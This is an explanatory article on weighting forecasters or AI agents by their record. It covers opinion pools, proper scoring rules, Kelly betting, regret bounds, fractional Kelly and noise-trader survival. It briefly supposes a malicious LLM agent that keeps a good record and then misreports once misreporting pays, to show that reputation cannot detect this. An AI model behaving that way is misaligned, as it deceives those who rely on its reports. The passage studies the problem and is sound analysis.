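# Does reputation-weighted aggregation select trustworthy AI agents or risk-takers?

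## What it means to weight agents by their record

Reputation-weighted aggregation is a family of methods that combine several agents' answers into one, giving more influence to agents with better records. The agents may be people, trading programs, or AI agents built on large language models (LLMs). Prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if some event happens, have always worked roughly this way, since a trader who has won before has more money with which to move the price. Builders of AI systems now deliberately weight agents by their records. In multi-agent debate, several LLM agents answer the same query, discuss their answers and then merge them. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a naive version of the merging step that reuses each agent's historical weight, so three agents of high reputation can outvote seven others.

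Weighting agents by their record is based on the idea that a good record is evidence of a desirable quality. It often is, but a balance or a score is a single number that different things can raise, including a willingness to take large risks. Which of them matters most depends on how the system computes its weights.

### The combined forecast and the source of its weights

Suppose that n agents each report a probability for the same event, and call agent i's report pᵢ. The combined forecast is

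P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each weight wᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and the weights sum to one. Statisticians call this a linear opinion pool, and *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) treats it as a standard way to combine expert opinion. An agent's weight is its share of influence on P. If three agents report 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, equal weights give 0.6, while weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.78.

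The formula doesn't specify where the weights come from, and systems in use take them from at least four sources. One is wealth, a balance that an agent bets on outcomes and that grows or shrinks with the results. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) proved in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that if every trader bets to maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth (Kelly betting), the market price equals the combined forecast above, with each trader weighted by its share of total wealth. The experiments in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) use a similar setup, in which ten LLM agents start with $100 each and keep their winnings and losses over 50 questions. An agent that is 90% confident in an answer priced at 0.5 spends 40% of its wealth on it, the difference between its confidence and the price, so a more confident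 agent bets a larger share of its wealth at a given price.

Stake is money that an agent or its backer puts up, and it need not come from past success. *Credibility Governance* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) simulates a "one-dollar, one-vote" system in which an LLM agent's influence is its balance times its confidence, and the balance grows with the progress of whatever the agent supported. Stake of this kind is hard to distinguish from wealth. Bittensor, a network that pays tokens for machine-learning work, sets rewards by combining stake with measured performance, according to *Bittensor Protocol* (2025).

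Credit consists of internal units that a system pays for results it judges useful. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, built a scheme that fits this description, though their own term is a credibility score. Each agent begins at a default such as 0.5. After each query the system grades the team's answer with a reward r between −1 and 1, and either a game-theoretic formula or another LLM acting as judge estimates each agent's contribution. Then

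new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × r)

where η is a learning rate. With η at 0.1 and a contribution of 0.5, a fully successful answer raises a score of 0.5 to 0.525, and a thoroughly bad one lowers it to 0.475.

Reputation is a score computed from ratings or from the record of past tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines it as an agent's public and verifiable history of reliability. What counts as reliability varies a good deal between systems. In the mechanism that He and colleagues favour over staking, an agent's credibility rises when collective support moves towards the option it backed, and rises more if it backed that option early. They use this later agreement as a stand-in for evidence when the truth is slow to emerge, and they accept that coordinated manipulation can stop it from tracking the truth.

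| Source of weight | What it records | Who or what sets it | Can it come from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Starting balance plus the net result of past bets | Outcomes, odds and the agent's own bet sizes | Only if the rules allow deposits |
| Stake | Funds at risk | The agent or its backer | Yes |
| Credit | Past results that a judge found useful | The judge | Not unless agents can buy or transfer it |
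| Reputation | Ratings, or performance on past tasks | Raters or a scoring formula | Not as money, but an agent can shape its record by taking only easy tasks |

### Scores, and why profit is not one

The obvious way to weight agents by accuracy alone is to score their forecasts, but some scores reward dishonest reports. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a weather forecaster whose payment equals the probability she assigned to the weather that occurs. She believes that tomorrow has a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. If she reports this honestly, her expected payment is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she pretends to be certain of sun, it is 0.7. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive to misreport by giving forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe.

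Two such rules are in general use. The Brier score of a yes/no forecast p is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and higher is better. A forecast of 0.8 gets a Brier score of 0.04 and a logarithmic score of −0.22 if the event happens, and 0.64 and −1.61 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes 0.8 therefore expects a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 and a logarithmic score of −0.50. Reporting 0.9 instead would worsen these to 0.17 and −0.54. In *Foresight Arena*, a benchmark for AI forecasters, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) give the general reason for the Brier score. If the true chance is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and the report affects only the first term, which is smallest when p = q.

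Counting correct forecasts is a cruder measure because it treats forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 alike. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns against using it as the main measure on yes/no questions because it is not strictly proper.

Proper scores can also disagree about which forecaster is more accurate, so the answer depends on the score chosen. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three outcomes whose true chances are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. A forecaster gives them probabilities of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, while market prices are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. The forecaster beats the market on the Brier score but has a worse expected logarithmic score (−2.73 against −2.09), because it gave so little probability to the most likely outcome.

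Ranking forecasters by profit can give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.6, and a contract that pays 1 if it happens costs 0.5. One forecaster says 0.45 and another says 0.9. The forecast of 0.45 is closer to the truth and has the better expected Brier score, 0.2625 against 0.33. But a forecaster who believes 0.45 will bet against the event and lose 0.10 per contract on average, while one who believes 0.9 will bet on it and gain 0.10. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses this pair to show that the better score can go with the lower return. The forecast of 0.9 earns money because it and the true chance are both above the price, and buying twice as many contracts would double the expected profit without making the forecaster any more accurate. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov decline to rank AI forecasters by trading profit because it mixes accuracy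 with timing, position size and appetite for risk.

Accuracy and profit are related. Gu and colleagues prove that, in a liquid enough market, every proper scoring rule has a matching way to size bets that makes a positive expected profit whenever the forecaster beats the market on that rule. For the Brier score, the matching bet is proportional to the gap between forecast and price. Whether accuracy turns into profit therefore depends on how bets are sized, which no forecast score measures. The mechanism in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) has each LLM agent submit a prediction and a separate wager.

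### Adding, multiplying and the size of a bet

An update rule turns an agent's record into a weight, and these rules are broadly either additive or multiplicative. An additive rule might give one point for each correct call and make weights proportional to points. The best-known multiplicative rule is weighted majority, described in Arora, Hazan and Kale's 2012 survey, *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*. Every agent starts with equal weight, and each wrong call multiplies the agent's weight by 1 − η, for some η of at most one half.

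The two behave very differently over time. Let one agent be right 60% of the time and another 50%, with η at 0.1. After 100 typical rounds, the additive rule gives the better agent 55% of the weight and the multiplicative rule gives it 74%. After 1,000 rounds the additive split is still 55 to 45, whereas the multiplicative rule has handed the better agent more than 99.99%. (A common variant multiplies by the exponential of minus η times the loss. This is why the scheme of He and colleagues is multiplicative in effect: credibility itself changes by addition, but influence is an exponential function of credibility.)

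Wealth is also updated multiplicatively, but each agent in effect chooses its own η, because its balance changes in proportion to what it bet. In weighted majority, the designer chooses one η for all agents.

When gains and losses compound, average wealth can grow while the typical player loses money. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, consider a fair coin that turns $1 into $1.50 on heads and $0.60 on tails. A player who bets a separate $1 on each toss gains five cents a toss on average, and over a long run the player's actual gain per toss is close to that. If the player instead bets the whole balance each time, the average over all possible histories grows by 5% a toss, but one head and one tail together multiply the balance by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical player's balance therefore shrinks, and the average rises because a few players win extraordinary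 amounts.

In a simple model, an agent faces a long series of independent yes/no events and may bet any fraction f of its balance on each, at even odds, against a counterparty outside the group. An informed agent calls the events correctly 60% of the time, an uninformed one 50%. Each win multiplies the balance by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f. The informed agent's expected gain per round is 0.2f of its balance, which is largest when it bets everything, but an agent that does so is almost sure to be ruined before long. After 300 rounds, the median informed agent that bets 5% each time has multiplied its balance by about 14. At 20%, the Kelly fraction, the multiple is about 420. At 40%, the median agent has lost about half its money, even though the mean balance has grown about ten-billionfold.

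Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, tested this set-up with real money. They gave 61 people, mostly finance students and young professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin, and told them it came up heads 60% of the time. In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, steadily betting 10% to 20% of the balance would have taken 95% of players to the $250 cap. Only 21% of the actual players reached the cap, while 28% went bust, and eighteen players bet everything on a single flip at some point. All of them had the same information. Some wasted it by betting on tails, but much of the spread in final balances came from how much they bet.

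### Five properties behind one number

A high weight might reflect accuracy, risk appetite (how much of its balance an agent bets, given its beliefs and the odds), luck, outside money, or trustworthiness. Trustworthiness here means the disposition to act as expected on new tasks, including when misbehaviour would benefit the agent. To separate these factors, the examples below start with an informed agent that has a balance of 100, bets 20% of it each round and gets six out of ten calls right. Each of the other agents differs from it in only one respect. An agent's weight is its share of the total balance.

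| Agent | What differs | Balance after 10 rounds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 122 | 13% |
| Less accurate | Has a 50% chance on each call; gets five right | 82 | 9% |
| Bolder | Bets 40% each round | 98 | 10% |
| Luckier | Gets eight right, with the same 60% chance on each call | 275 | 29% |
| Better funded | Starts with 200 | 245 | 26% |
| Less trustworthy | Will misreport in round 11 if that pays | 122 | 13% |

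More than half of the total weight goes to the lucky agent and the well-funded one, though neither knows anything that the baseline agent doesn't. An informed agent would be this lucky about one time in six, getting eight or more calls right out of ten. Ten rounds are too few to tell skill from luck. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 resolved forecasts to detect, with 80% probability, a true Brier-score advantage of 0.02 over the market. Whether boldness helps also depends on luck. With six calls right, the bolder agent falls behind the baseline, but with eight right it would have had 531, nearly double the lucky agent's balance.

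The untrustworthy agent is a harder case because its record is identical to the baseline agent's. Neither more of the same rounds nor a better scoring rule would separate them. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that an LLM agent's past performance may not predict its behaviour on new tasks if the agent is malicious and can adapt. Tomašev and colleagues define reputation as an agent's public history and trust as a threshold that each delegator sets privately and according to context. An agent with a high reputation may therefore still fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes task.

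A different update rule would have produced a different table. Under weighted majority with equal starting weights, bet sizes and outside funds have no effect, so the bolder and better-funded agents end up with the same weight as the baseline. Weight also depends on the other agents in the population. An agent that is right 60% of the time gains weight among agents that are right half the time and loses it among agents that are right 70% of the time. Whether weighting by record selects for trustworthiness or for risk-taking therefore depends on the update rule, the time horizon and the population.

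*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) specifies a 40-round betting pool in which LLM agents see the same binary signal with no noise, 10% noise or 25% noise. The preregistered prediction is that agents with cleaner signals will finish wealthier in at least four out of five runs, and that two agents with identical signals will finish with nearly equal wealth. In the underlying theory, every agent spreads its whole balance across the outcomes in proportion to its beliefs, which leaves no room for differences in risk appetite.

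## When wealth flows to the most accurate forecaster

The rule of spreading one's whole balance across the outcomes in proportion to one's beliefs goes back to Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). Kelly imagined a gambler who receives advance word of results over a noisy channel and can bet on them at fair odds. The maximum exponential growth rate of the gambler's money equals the rate at which the channel transmits information. An agent that calls even-odds events correctly 60% of the time receives about 0.0201 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) per event. Over 300 rounds that comes to 6.04 nats, and e^6.04 is about 420, the multiple that the median 20% bettor reached in the earlier model of even-odds bets.

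The growth of a Kelly bettor's wealth therefore measures their knowledge. Beygelzimer and colleagues used this to show that a market of Kelly bettors shifts influence to the best forecaster among them. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, and each line relies on an assumption that may not hold in a real system.

### The Kelly fraction

Let a contract cost m and pay 1 if an event happens. An agent believes that the event has probability p, which is above m, and spends a fraction f of its wealth on contracts. Each unit of wealth then becomes 1 − f + f/m if the event happens and 1 − f if it doesn't. A Kelly bettor chooses f to maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth:

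p ln(1 − f + f/m) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives

p(1 − m)/(m + f(1 − m)) = (1 − p)/(1 − f)

and multiplying out leaves f(1 − m) = p − m, so

f = (p − m)/(1 − m)

An agent that thinks the event is less likely than the price implies buys the opposite contract at 1 − m, and the same steps give a fraction of (m − p)/m. At a price of 0.5, the Kelly bet is 20% of wealth for an agent with a belief of 0.6 and 80% for one with a belief of 0.9. The LLM agents described earlier that spend 40% of their wealth at a belief of 0.9 are betting half the Kelly amount.

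The logarithm is used because each round multiplies an agent's balance by some factor. The logarithms of these factors add, and over many rounds their average settles near its expected value. In the long run, a Kelly bettor almost surely ends up richer than an otherwise identical agent that sizes its bets differently.

Substituting f into the two possible results shows that the agent's wealth is multiplied by p/m if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. In both cases the factor is the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome, divided by that outcome's price. The agent would get the same result by splitting its whole balance between the two outcomes in proportion to its beliefs. It would then hold contracts on both sides, but a matched pair costs 1 and always pays 1, so the overlap is equivalent to cash.

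### Price, Bayes' rule and the regret bound

Now let n agents bet against one another in this way, with their wealth adding up to 1. Agent i wants to hold wᵢ(pᵢ − m)/(m(1 − m)) contracts, where a negative number means that it bets against the event. Purchases and sales balance only if these quantities add up to zero, which requires

m = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

This is the linear opinion pool again, with shares of wealth as the weights.

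If two agents with equal wealth assign an event probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, the price is 0.55. The second agent bets 56% of its wealth on the event and the first bets 45% of its wealth against it, so each holds about 0.505 contracts if their combined wealth is 1. If the event happens, the second agent's share of the total wealth rises from 50% to 0.5 × 0.8/0.55, or 73%. If it doesn't, the share falls to 22%.

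Bayes' rule gives the same numbers. Suppose an observer starts with a probability wᵢ that agent i's forecasts are the true chances. After the event happens, the observer should revise this to wᵢpᵢ divided by the overall probability of the event, which is the sum of all the wᵢpᵢ. That sum is also the price, m, so the revised probability wᵢpᵢ/m equals agent i's new share of wealth. This holds even if the agents never change their beliefs. In a simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, 100 agents with fixed beliefs bet on an event that happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds. After those rounds, agents with beliefs near two thirds held most of the wealth, and its distribution matched the one a Bayesian would have computed from the 15 outcomes.

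Bayes' rule is the right way to learn if one of the agents really does have the true chances. The regret bound doesn't need that assumption. Let L be the log loss of the price, meaning the sum over all rounds of −ln(price of what happened), and let Lᵢ be the same sum for agent i's own forecasts. Multiplying together agent i's gains and losses from every round gives

final wealth of agent i = wᵢ × e^(L − Lᵢ)

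where wᵢ is its starting wealth. Betting only moves wealth between agents, so no agent can end up with more than the total, which is 1. Hence wᵢ × e^(L − Lᵢ) ≤ 1, and taking logarithms gives

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ)

This holds for every agent, including whichever turns out to be best. With ten agents that start with equal wealth, the price's total log loss exceeds the best agent's by at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, whether they bet for 10 rounds or 10,000. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes and the forecasts.

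Starting wealth enters the bound only through a logarithm. An agent that starts with twice as much as another has a one-time advantage of ln 2, or 0.69 nats of log score, so in a closed market starting wealth matters less as forecasts accumulate. But an agent that gives probability zero to something that then happens loses all its wealth and cannot recover, however accurate its later forecasts are.

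### The same weights without any betting

A system can have these weights without running a market. The operator collects the forecasts, multiplies each agent's weight by the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome, and rescales the weights to sum to one. That probability is the exponential of the agent's logarithmic score, so this is exponential weighting by log score. *Soft-Bayes* (Orseau, Lattimore and Legg, 2019) treats it as the special case of its algorithm with a learning rate of 1, and shows that this setting is best if the aim is only to keep up with the best single forecaster. As with weighted majority, risk appetite has no effect on the result.

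Beygelzimer and colleagues show that if agents in a market bet different fractions of the Kelly amount, each agent's influence on the price is proportional to that fraction times its wealth. Suppose the two agents above still have equal wealth, but the one that puts the probability at 0.8 bets only a quarter of the Kelly amount. The price drops from 0.55 to 0.40 because this cautious agent now has only a fifth of the influence, even though it still owns half the money and its forecast hasn't changed.

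Wagering systems can also reproduce the scored version. An appendix to *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* analyses a pool in which every model stakes its whole balance each round and is paid according to how the probability it gave the actual outcome compares with the pool's. The balances again follow Bayes' rule, and the pool's total log loss exceeds any single model's by at most ln(1/that model's initial weight).

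If all agents start with equal wealth and forecast each event once, Kelly wealth and total log score rank them identically. The rankings can differ when agents change their forecasts before the result is in. Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, had pairs of models forecast the winner of a simulated game to 100 points, updating their forecasts and betting against each other after every point. One model in each pair was correct. When the other overreacted to the last ten points, the correct model finished with more money in 96% of games but had the better average log loss in only 73%. When neither model overreacted, the comparison depended on which was correct. If the true chance of winning a point was 0.50 and the wrong model assumed 0.53, the correct model finished with more money in 55% of games and had the better average log loss in 50%. With the two values swapped,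 the figures were 76% for money and 81% for log loss. When balances carried over through 50 games, wealth did at least as well as the averages in 108 of 110 pairings.

Beuoy's averages count a forecast at full weight at every point, even when it has barely changed since the last one, whereas a Kelly bettor places hardly any new bet on it. That probably explains much of the difference, and it is a reason to choose carefully how often a system scores an agent's forecasts of the same event.

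### The best agent and the best combination

The regret bound compares the price with the best single agent, and that agent may not be very good. Kets, Pennock and colleagues (2014), in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied the two agents with beliefs of 0.3 and 0.8 over a long series of events whose true chance is 0.6. Neither agent ever changes its belief. In each round the logarithm of the ratio of their weights changes, on average, by

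0.6 ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.2/0.7) ≈ 0.087

in favour of the second agent. In a typical run its weight relative to the first agent's therefore grows tenfold about every 26 rounds (2.303 divided by 0.087). Kets and colleagues proved that in a market of Kelly bettors with fixed beliefs, the agent with the best expected log score almost surely ends up with all the wealth, and the price converges to its belief. Here the price goes to 0.8.

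The table shows a typical run in which the event happens in exactly 60% of rounds. The last column gives the relative entropy of the price, which is how much its expected log loss per round exceeds that of a forecast of 0.6.

| Rounds | Weight of the 0.8 agent | Price | Excess log loss (nats per round) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.55 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 71% | 0.65 | 0.006 |
| 25 | 90% | 0.75 | 0.054 |
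| 50 | 99% | 0.79 | 0.097 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 0.80 | 0.105 |

The price passes the true probability of 0.6 after about five rounds and keeps rising. By round 100 the better agent, which forecasts 0.8, holds nearly all the wealth, and the combined forecast has about twenty times the excess loss it had with equal weights. Fixed weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would have given 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.6 in every round, with no excess loss. The market loses about 105 nats more than this fixed combination every 1,000 rounds, although its total loss never exceeds the 0.8 agent's by more than 0.69 nats.

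This happens because the agents err on opposite sides of the truth, so their errors cancel as long as both have some weight. Losing that cancellation matters much less if one agent is roughly right. In the simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, the beliefs of the 100 agents were spread across the range from 0 to 1, and the price closely followed the observed frequency of the event.

*Soft-Bayes* and *AdaWeather* (2026), which mixes probabilistic weather forecasts, point out that matching the best fixed combination of forecasters is a stricter goal than matching the best single forecaster. Giving one forecaster all the weight is a fixed combination, so the best combination is never worse than the best single forecaster.

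"Best" also means best by log score. The 0.8 agent has the better Brier score whenever the true chance is above the midpoint of 0.55, but wealth goes to it only above about 0.561. At a true chance of 0.555, it would have the better Brier score and still lose all its wealth. Similarly, the forecaster in the three-outcome example from Gu and colleagues has the better Brier score, but it would lose 28% of its balance in an average round if it bet by the Kelly rule.

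Even by log score, the better agent, at 0.8, needs roughly 420 rounds to have a 95% chance of being ahead of the 0.3 agent. After 26 rounds, the 0.3 agent is still ahead about a third of the time. The lead takes this long to become reliable because a single round moves the log ratio of weights up by 0.98 or down by 1.25, while the average gain is only 0.087 per round.

### Betting less than the Kelly amount

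Many gamblers bet a fixed part c of the Kelly amount to reduce their risk. This is fractional Kelly betting, and Beygelzimer and colleagues give it another interpretation. The fraction bet can be rewritten as

c(p − m)/(1 − m) = (p′ − m)/(1 − m), where p′ = cp + (1 − c)m

The right-hand side is the full Kelly bet of an agent that believes p′, so a fractional Kelly bettor acts as if it had moved its belief part of the way to the price. At a price of 0.55, an agent that believes 0.8 and bets half the Kelly amount acts like a full Kelly bettor that believes 0.675. Moving toward the price is sensible if the price contains information the agent lacks. If the agent's belief rests on t observations and it thinks the price reflects t′ others, a Bayesian calculation gives c = t/(t + t′). In ProbabilitySports, an online prediction contest, the plain average of the forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants.

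Kets and colleagues simulated their two-agent market with different values of c, running each version 1,000 times for 100,000 rounds each. With full Kelly betting, only the 0.8 agent survived, as their theorem requires. With c at 0.01, both agents survived with average weights of about 0.4 and 0.6, and the average price was close to the true probability of 0.6.

Smaller bets slow the transfer of wealth and also reverse it when one agent gets too rich. Suppose the 0.8 agent has nearly all the wealth, so the price is close to 0.8. With c at 0.01, the 0.3 agent acts as if it believed 0.795, which is slightly closer to the truth than 0.8, so it gains weight. With full Kelly betting, it would act on 0.3, which is a worse forecast than 0.8, and its weight would keep shrinking. If the 0.3 agent has nearly all the wealth instead, the 0.8 agent acts as if it believed 0.305 and gains weight.

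Bottazzi and Giachini (2016) turned this into an exact condition in *Far from the Madding Crowd*. Both agents survive if, whenever the price equals either agent's belief, the other agent acts on a forecast that is closer to the truth in relative entropy. With beliefs of 0.3 and 0.8 and a truth of 0.6, this holds for any c below about 0.85, so ordinary caution is enough to keep the less accurate agent in the market. If both beliefs are on the same side of the truth, however, the agent whose belief is nearer the truth ends up with all the wealth, whatever the value of c.

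Kets and colleagues proved the claim about average weights and prices for full Kelly betting. Bottazzi and Giachini later noted that economists had in essence known this result since 1992. The simulations supported the further claim that the average price approaches the truth as c shrinks to zero, but it remained a conjecture until Bottazzi and Giachini confirmed it with a diffusion approximation, a standard technique that replaces many small random steps with continuous random motion. As c approaches zero, the price also stops fluctuating.

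Bottazzi and Giachini found that, for any fixed c, the market does less well than the simulations had suggested. When both agents survive, the price never settles but keeps moving across the whole range between their beliefs, coming arbitrarily close to each again and again. Its average also usually differs from the true chance, leaning towards the belief of the agent with the lower relative entropy. They repeated the simulation with c at 0.01 a million times and found a statistically clear gap between the average price and the true chance for many values of the true chance. They argue that the earlier study missed this gap because prices in successive rounds are strongly correlated, which made its confidence intervals too wide. The gap is much larger when agents bet half or a quarter of the Kelly amount.

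In one of their examples, the average price is further from the truth than one agent's belief is. The truth is 0.2, the beliefs are 0.1 and 0.32, c is 0.96, and the average price is 0.319. But they also proved that whenever both agents survive, the average price is more accurate than either belief by relative entropy, which is the measure that governs wealth.

The price of small bets is slow learning. In the example with c at 0.01, the gap between the expected price and the truth halves only about every 280 rounds once it is small. Orseau and colleagues make the trade-off precise, though they were designing a forecasting algorithm and had no market in mind. Their algorithm multiplies each weight by

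1 − η + η × (probability the agent gave to the outcome)/(probability the combined forecast gave to it)

With η equal to c, this is how wealth changes when every agent bets the same fraction of the Kelly amount. Their theorems therefore also apply to that market, for any sequence of outcomes. If η is small and suited to the number of rounds T, the loss relative to the best fixed combination of N agents is at most 2√(TN ln N) + ln N. For two agents and 10,000 rounds, that is about 236 nats, with η at about 0.006. Full Kelly betting in the example of Kets and colleagues would lose about 1,046 nats relative to fixed weights of 0.4 and 0.6. However, the smaller η raises the limit on loss relative to the best single agent from ln N to (ln N)/η, or from 0.69 nats to nearly 120.

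A designer should therefore choose c to suit the agents. Full Kelly weights suit a group in which one agent is probably right and the task is to find it. Smaller fractions make more sense if the agents have different biases that might cancel out. Bottazzi and Giachini doubt that human traders would ever be cautious enough, since a c of 0.01 implies far more risk aversion than experiments find in people. This objection is weaker for software agents, because a designer can fix their bet sizes.

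Moving towards the price helps only if agents also hold on to what they know. Dindo and Massari (2020), in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, show that when agents naively learn from prices, the prices can become more accurate than the most accurate agent. Bottazzi and Giachini consider an imitator that goes further, replacing its belief with the last price in every round. If it trades against an agent with a fixed belief, the price drifts to that belief, even if the imitator knew the truth at the start. The imitator's original information soon stops affecting the price, whereas a fractional Kelly bettor keeps pulling the price towards its own belief.

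### What the results assume

The price formula assumes that everyone bets by the Kelly rule and ignores how their own bets move the price. The regret bound holds for any agent that bets by the Kelly rule, however the others bet, because its proof uses only that agent's gains and the fixed total of wealth. The bound does not cover an accurate agent that bets differently, and if such an agent goes broke by staking everything, the market loses that agent's information. Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that wealth may in such cases go to a Kelly bettor with a worse record, and they suggest that markets offer Kelly betting as an explicit option. Different conditions determine which agents survive when agents differ in their risk preferences and also spend part of their wealth.

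Total wealth must also stay constant. If deposits to other agents multiply the total by K, the same proof gives a weaker bound of Lᵢ + ln(K/wᵢ). A single deposit that doubles the total raises the bound by about 0.69 nats, but regular deposits can raise the loss without limit. In the example of Kets and colleagues, a backer who topped up the 0.3 agent's balance by about 9% each round would cancel the other agent's whole advantage in accuracy. Fees and trading costs also break the formulas. Gu and colleagues point out that platform fees, limited liquidity and gaps between buying and selling prices weaken the link between accuracy and profit on exchanges that match individual orders, such as Kalshi and Polymarket.

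The outcomes have to become known, too. Beuoy shows how wealth can move before then, by valuing open bets at the current consensus. In his example, Bob and Alice start with $50 each and forecast a basketball game at the start of each quarter. Bob gives the home team chances of 80%, 50%, 50% and 80%, and Alice gives 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. Because they agree by the last quarter, their bets cancel out, and Alice finishes $9.45 ahead whoever wins the game. If the final 80% is a good forecast, she has earned the money by reaching it first, but if both are wrong, she has gained weight for anticipating a shared mistake. The two cases can't be distinguished in a system where the true outcome is never known.

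Finally, the agents must report what they believe. The constant regret bound in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* assumes that every model reports honestly and stakes its whole balance. The paper contrasts this with an earlier scheme that gives strategic forecasters a reason to be honest but has a regret bound that grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

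## When risk preferences decide who survives

The Kelly results apply to agents that all size their bets by the same rule and reinvest all their winnings. Traders in real markets do neither, and economists have disagreed since the 1950s about whether markets still favour accurate traders. Under the market selection hypothesis, wealth moves to the traders with the best forecasts until prices reflect those forecasts.

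The hypothesis began as an argument about firms. Critics of economic theory had objected that managers lack the information to maximise profits. Armen Alchian replied in 1950 that firms need not try, because "those who realize positive profits are the survivors", whatever reasoning lay behind the profits (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?*, 2023). Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that competition favours firms that act as if they maximised returns. He argued that any other firm tends to lose resources and can last only if someone outside supplies more. Paul Cootner extended the idea to traders in 1964, according to Blume and Easley's *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008).

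Alchian's version is easier to defend but makes a weaker claim. A firm that gambled recklessly and won survives just as well as one that planned carefully.

### Noise traders

The best-known challenge is *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, by De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990). Noise traders are investors who mistake meaningless signals for information. In the model, two assets pay the same fixed dividend. One always costs 1, while the price of the other depends on demand. Each generation buys when young and sells to the next when old. Sophisticated investors have correct expectations about prices. Noise traders misjudge the next price by a random amount and are too optimistic on average.

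The dividends are certain, but the second asset's resale price is uncertain because nobody knows how optimistic the next generation of noise traders will be. Sophisticated investors therefore hold less of it, which lowers its price and raises its average return. Noise traders hold more of it and collect more of that return. Their optimism also pushes up the price they pay, and they buy most heavily when other noise traders are buying. If they are moderately optimistic, the gains can exceed these costs, and they earn more on average than investors who make no mistakes. They still have lower expected utility, because the extra return doesn't make up for the extra risk.

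A higher average return doesn't guarantee survival. De Long and colleagues warn that noise traders might be almost certain to end up poor, with a small chance of becoming very rich, like players who bet everything on each toss in Peters and Gell-Mann's coin game. A year later, *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) examined noise traders who misjudge how much returns vary. These traders can come to hold a large share of all wealth with probability close to one, provided their trades don't affect prices.

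This can happen because rational investors are often more cautious than is best for growth. Economists measure caution by relative risk aversion, γ. If an investor's γ is constant, the share of wealth they put into a risky asset is roughly the asset's expected premium divided by the product of γ and the asset's variance. Logarithmic utility has a γ of 1 and gives the Kelly bet. A rational investor with a γ of 2 bets half as much. One with the same γ who thinks the variance is half its true value bets the full Kelly amount, so their wealth grows faster in the long run.

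Blume and Easley object that traders who face fixed prices aren't trading with one another. If overconfident traders held most of the wealth, prices would reflect their beliefs, and rational traders might then profit by betting against them. Blume and Easley also reject the argument that noise traders can thrive as a group while most of them individually fall behind. They consider traders who each bet on a separate coin. Suppose each coin comes up heads 60% of the time and pays even odds. A Kelly bettor who believes the chance of heads is 80% gains an average of 12% a round, compared with 4% for one who knows the true chance. But the overconfident bettor's typical balance shrinks by about 8% a round, while the accurate bettor's grows by 2%. An infinitely large group of overconfident bettors would grow at the average rate and take over. In any finite group, every member eventually falls behind,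 so the group does too.

Blume and Easley regard the finite case as the relevant one because no market has infinitely many traders. How long "eventually" takes depends on the size of the group. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) models a continuum of traders, each negligibly small. In this model, risk attitudes affect survival, and "lucky" traders with wrong beliefs can outlast skilled ones. Prices still become efficient, even when the accurate traders die out.

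### The survival index

*Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) and *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) study markets in which the traders' own decisions set prices. A finite number of agents live forever. In each round they receive some of a single good, consume part of what they own and trade claims on the next round's supply. Agent i chooses its consumption to maximise the expected sum of βᵢᵗuᵢ(cᵢ) over all rounds, based on its own beliefs. Here cᵢ is its consumption in round t, uᵢ is its utility function, and βᵢ is its discount factor, a number below 1 that is higher for more patient agents.

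The result depends on several assumptions. Markets must be complete, meaning agents can trade a contract on every possible outcome and so can bet on any disagreement. The total supply of the good must stay between two fixed positive limits. Agents must save and bet optimally given their beliefs. Each agent must assign nonzero probability to everything that can happen, and its marginal utility (the value of a little more consumption) must rise without limit as its consumption approaches zero.

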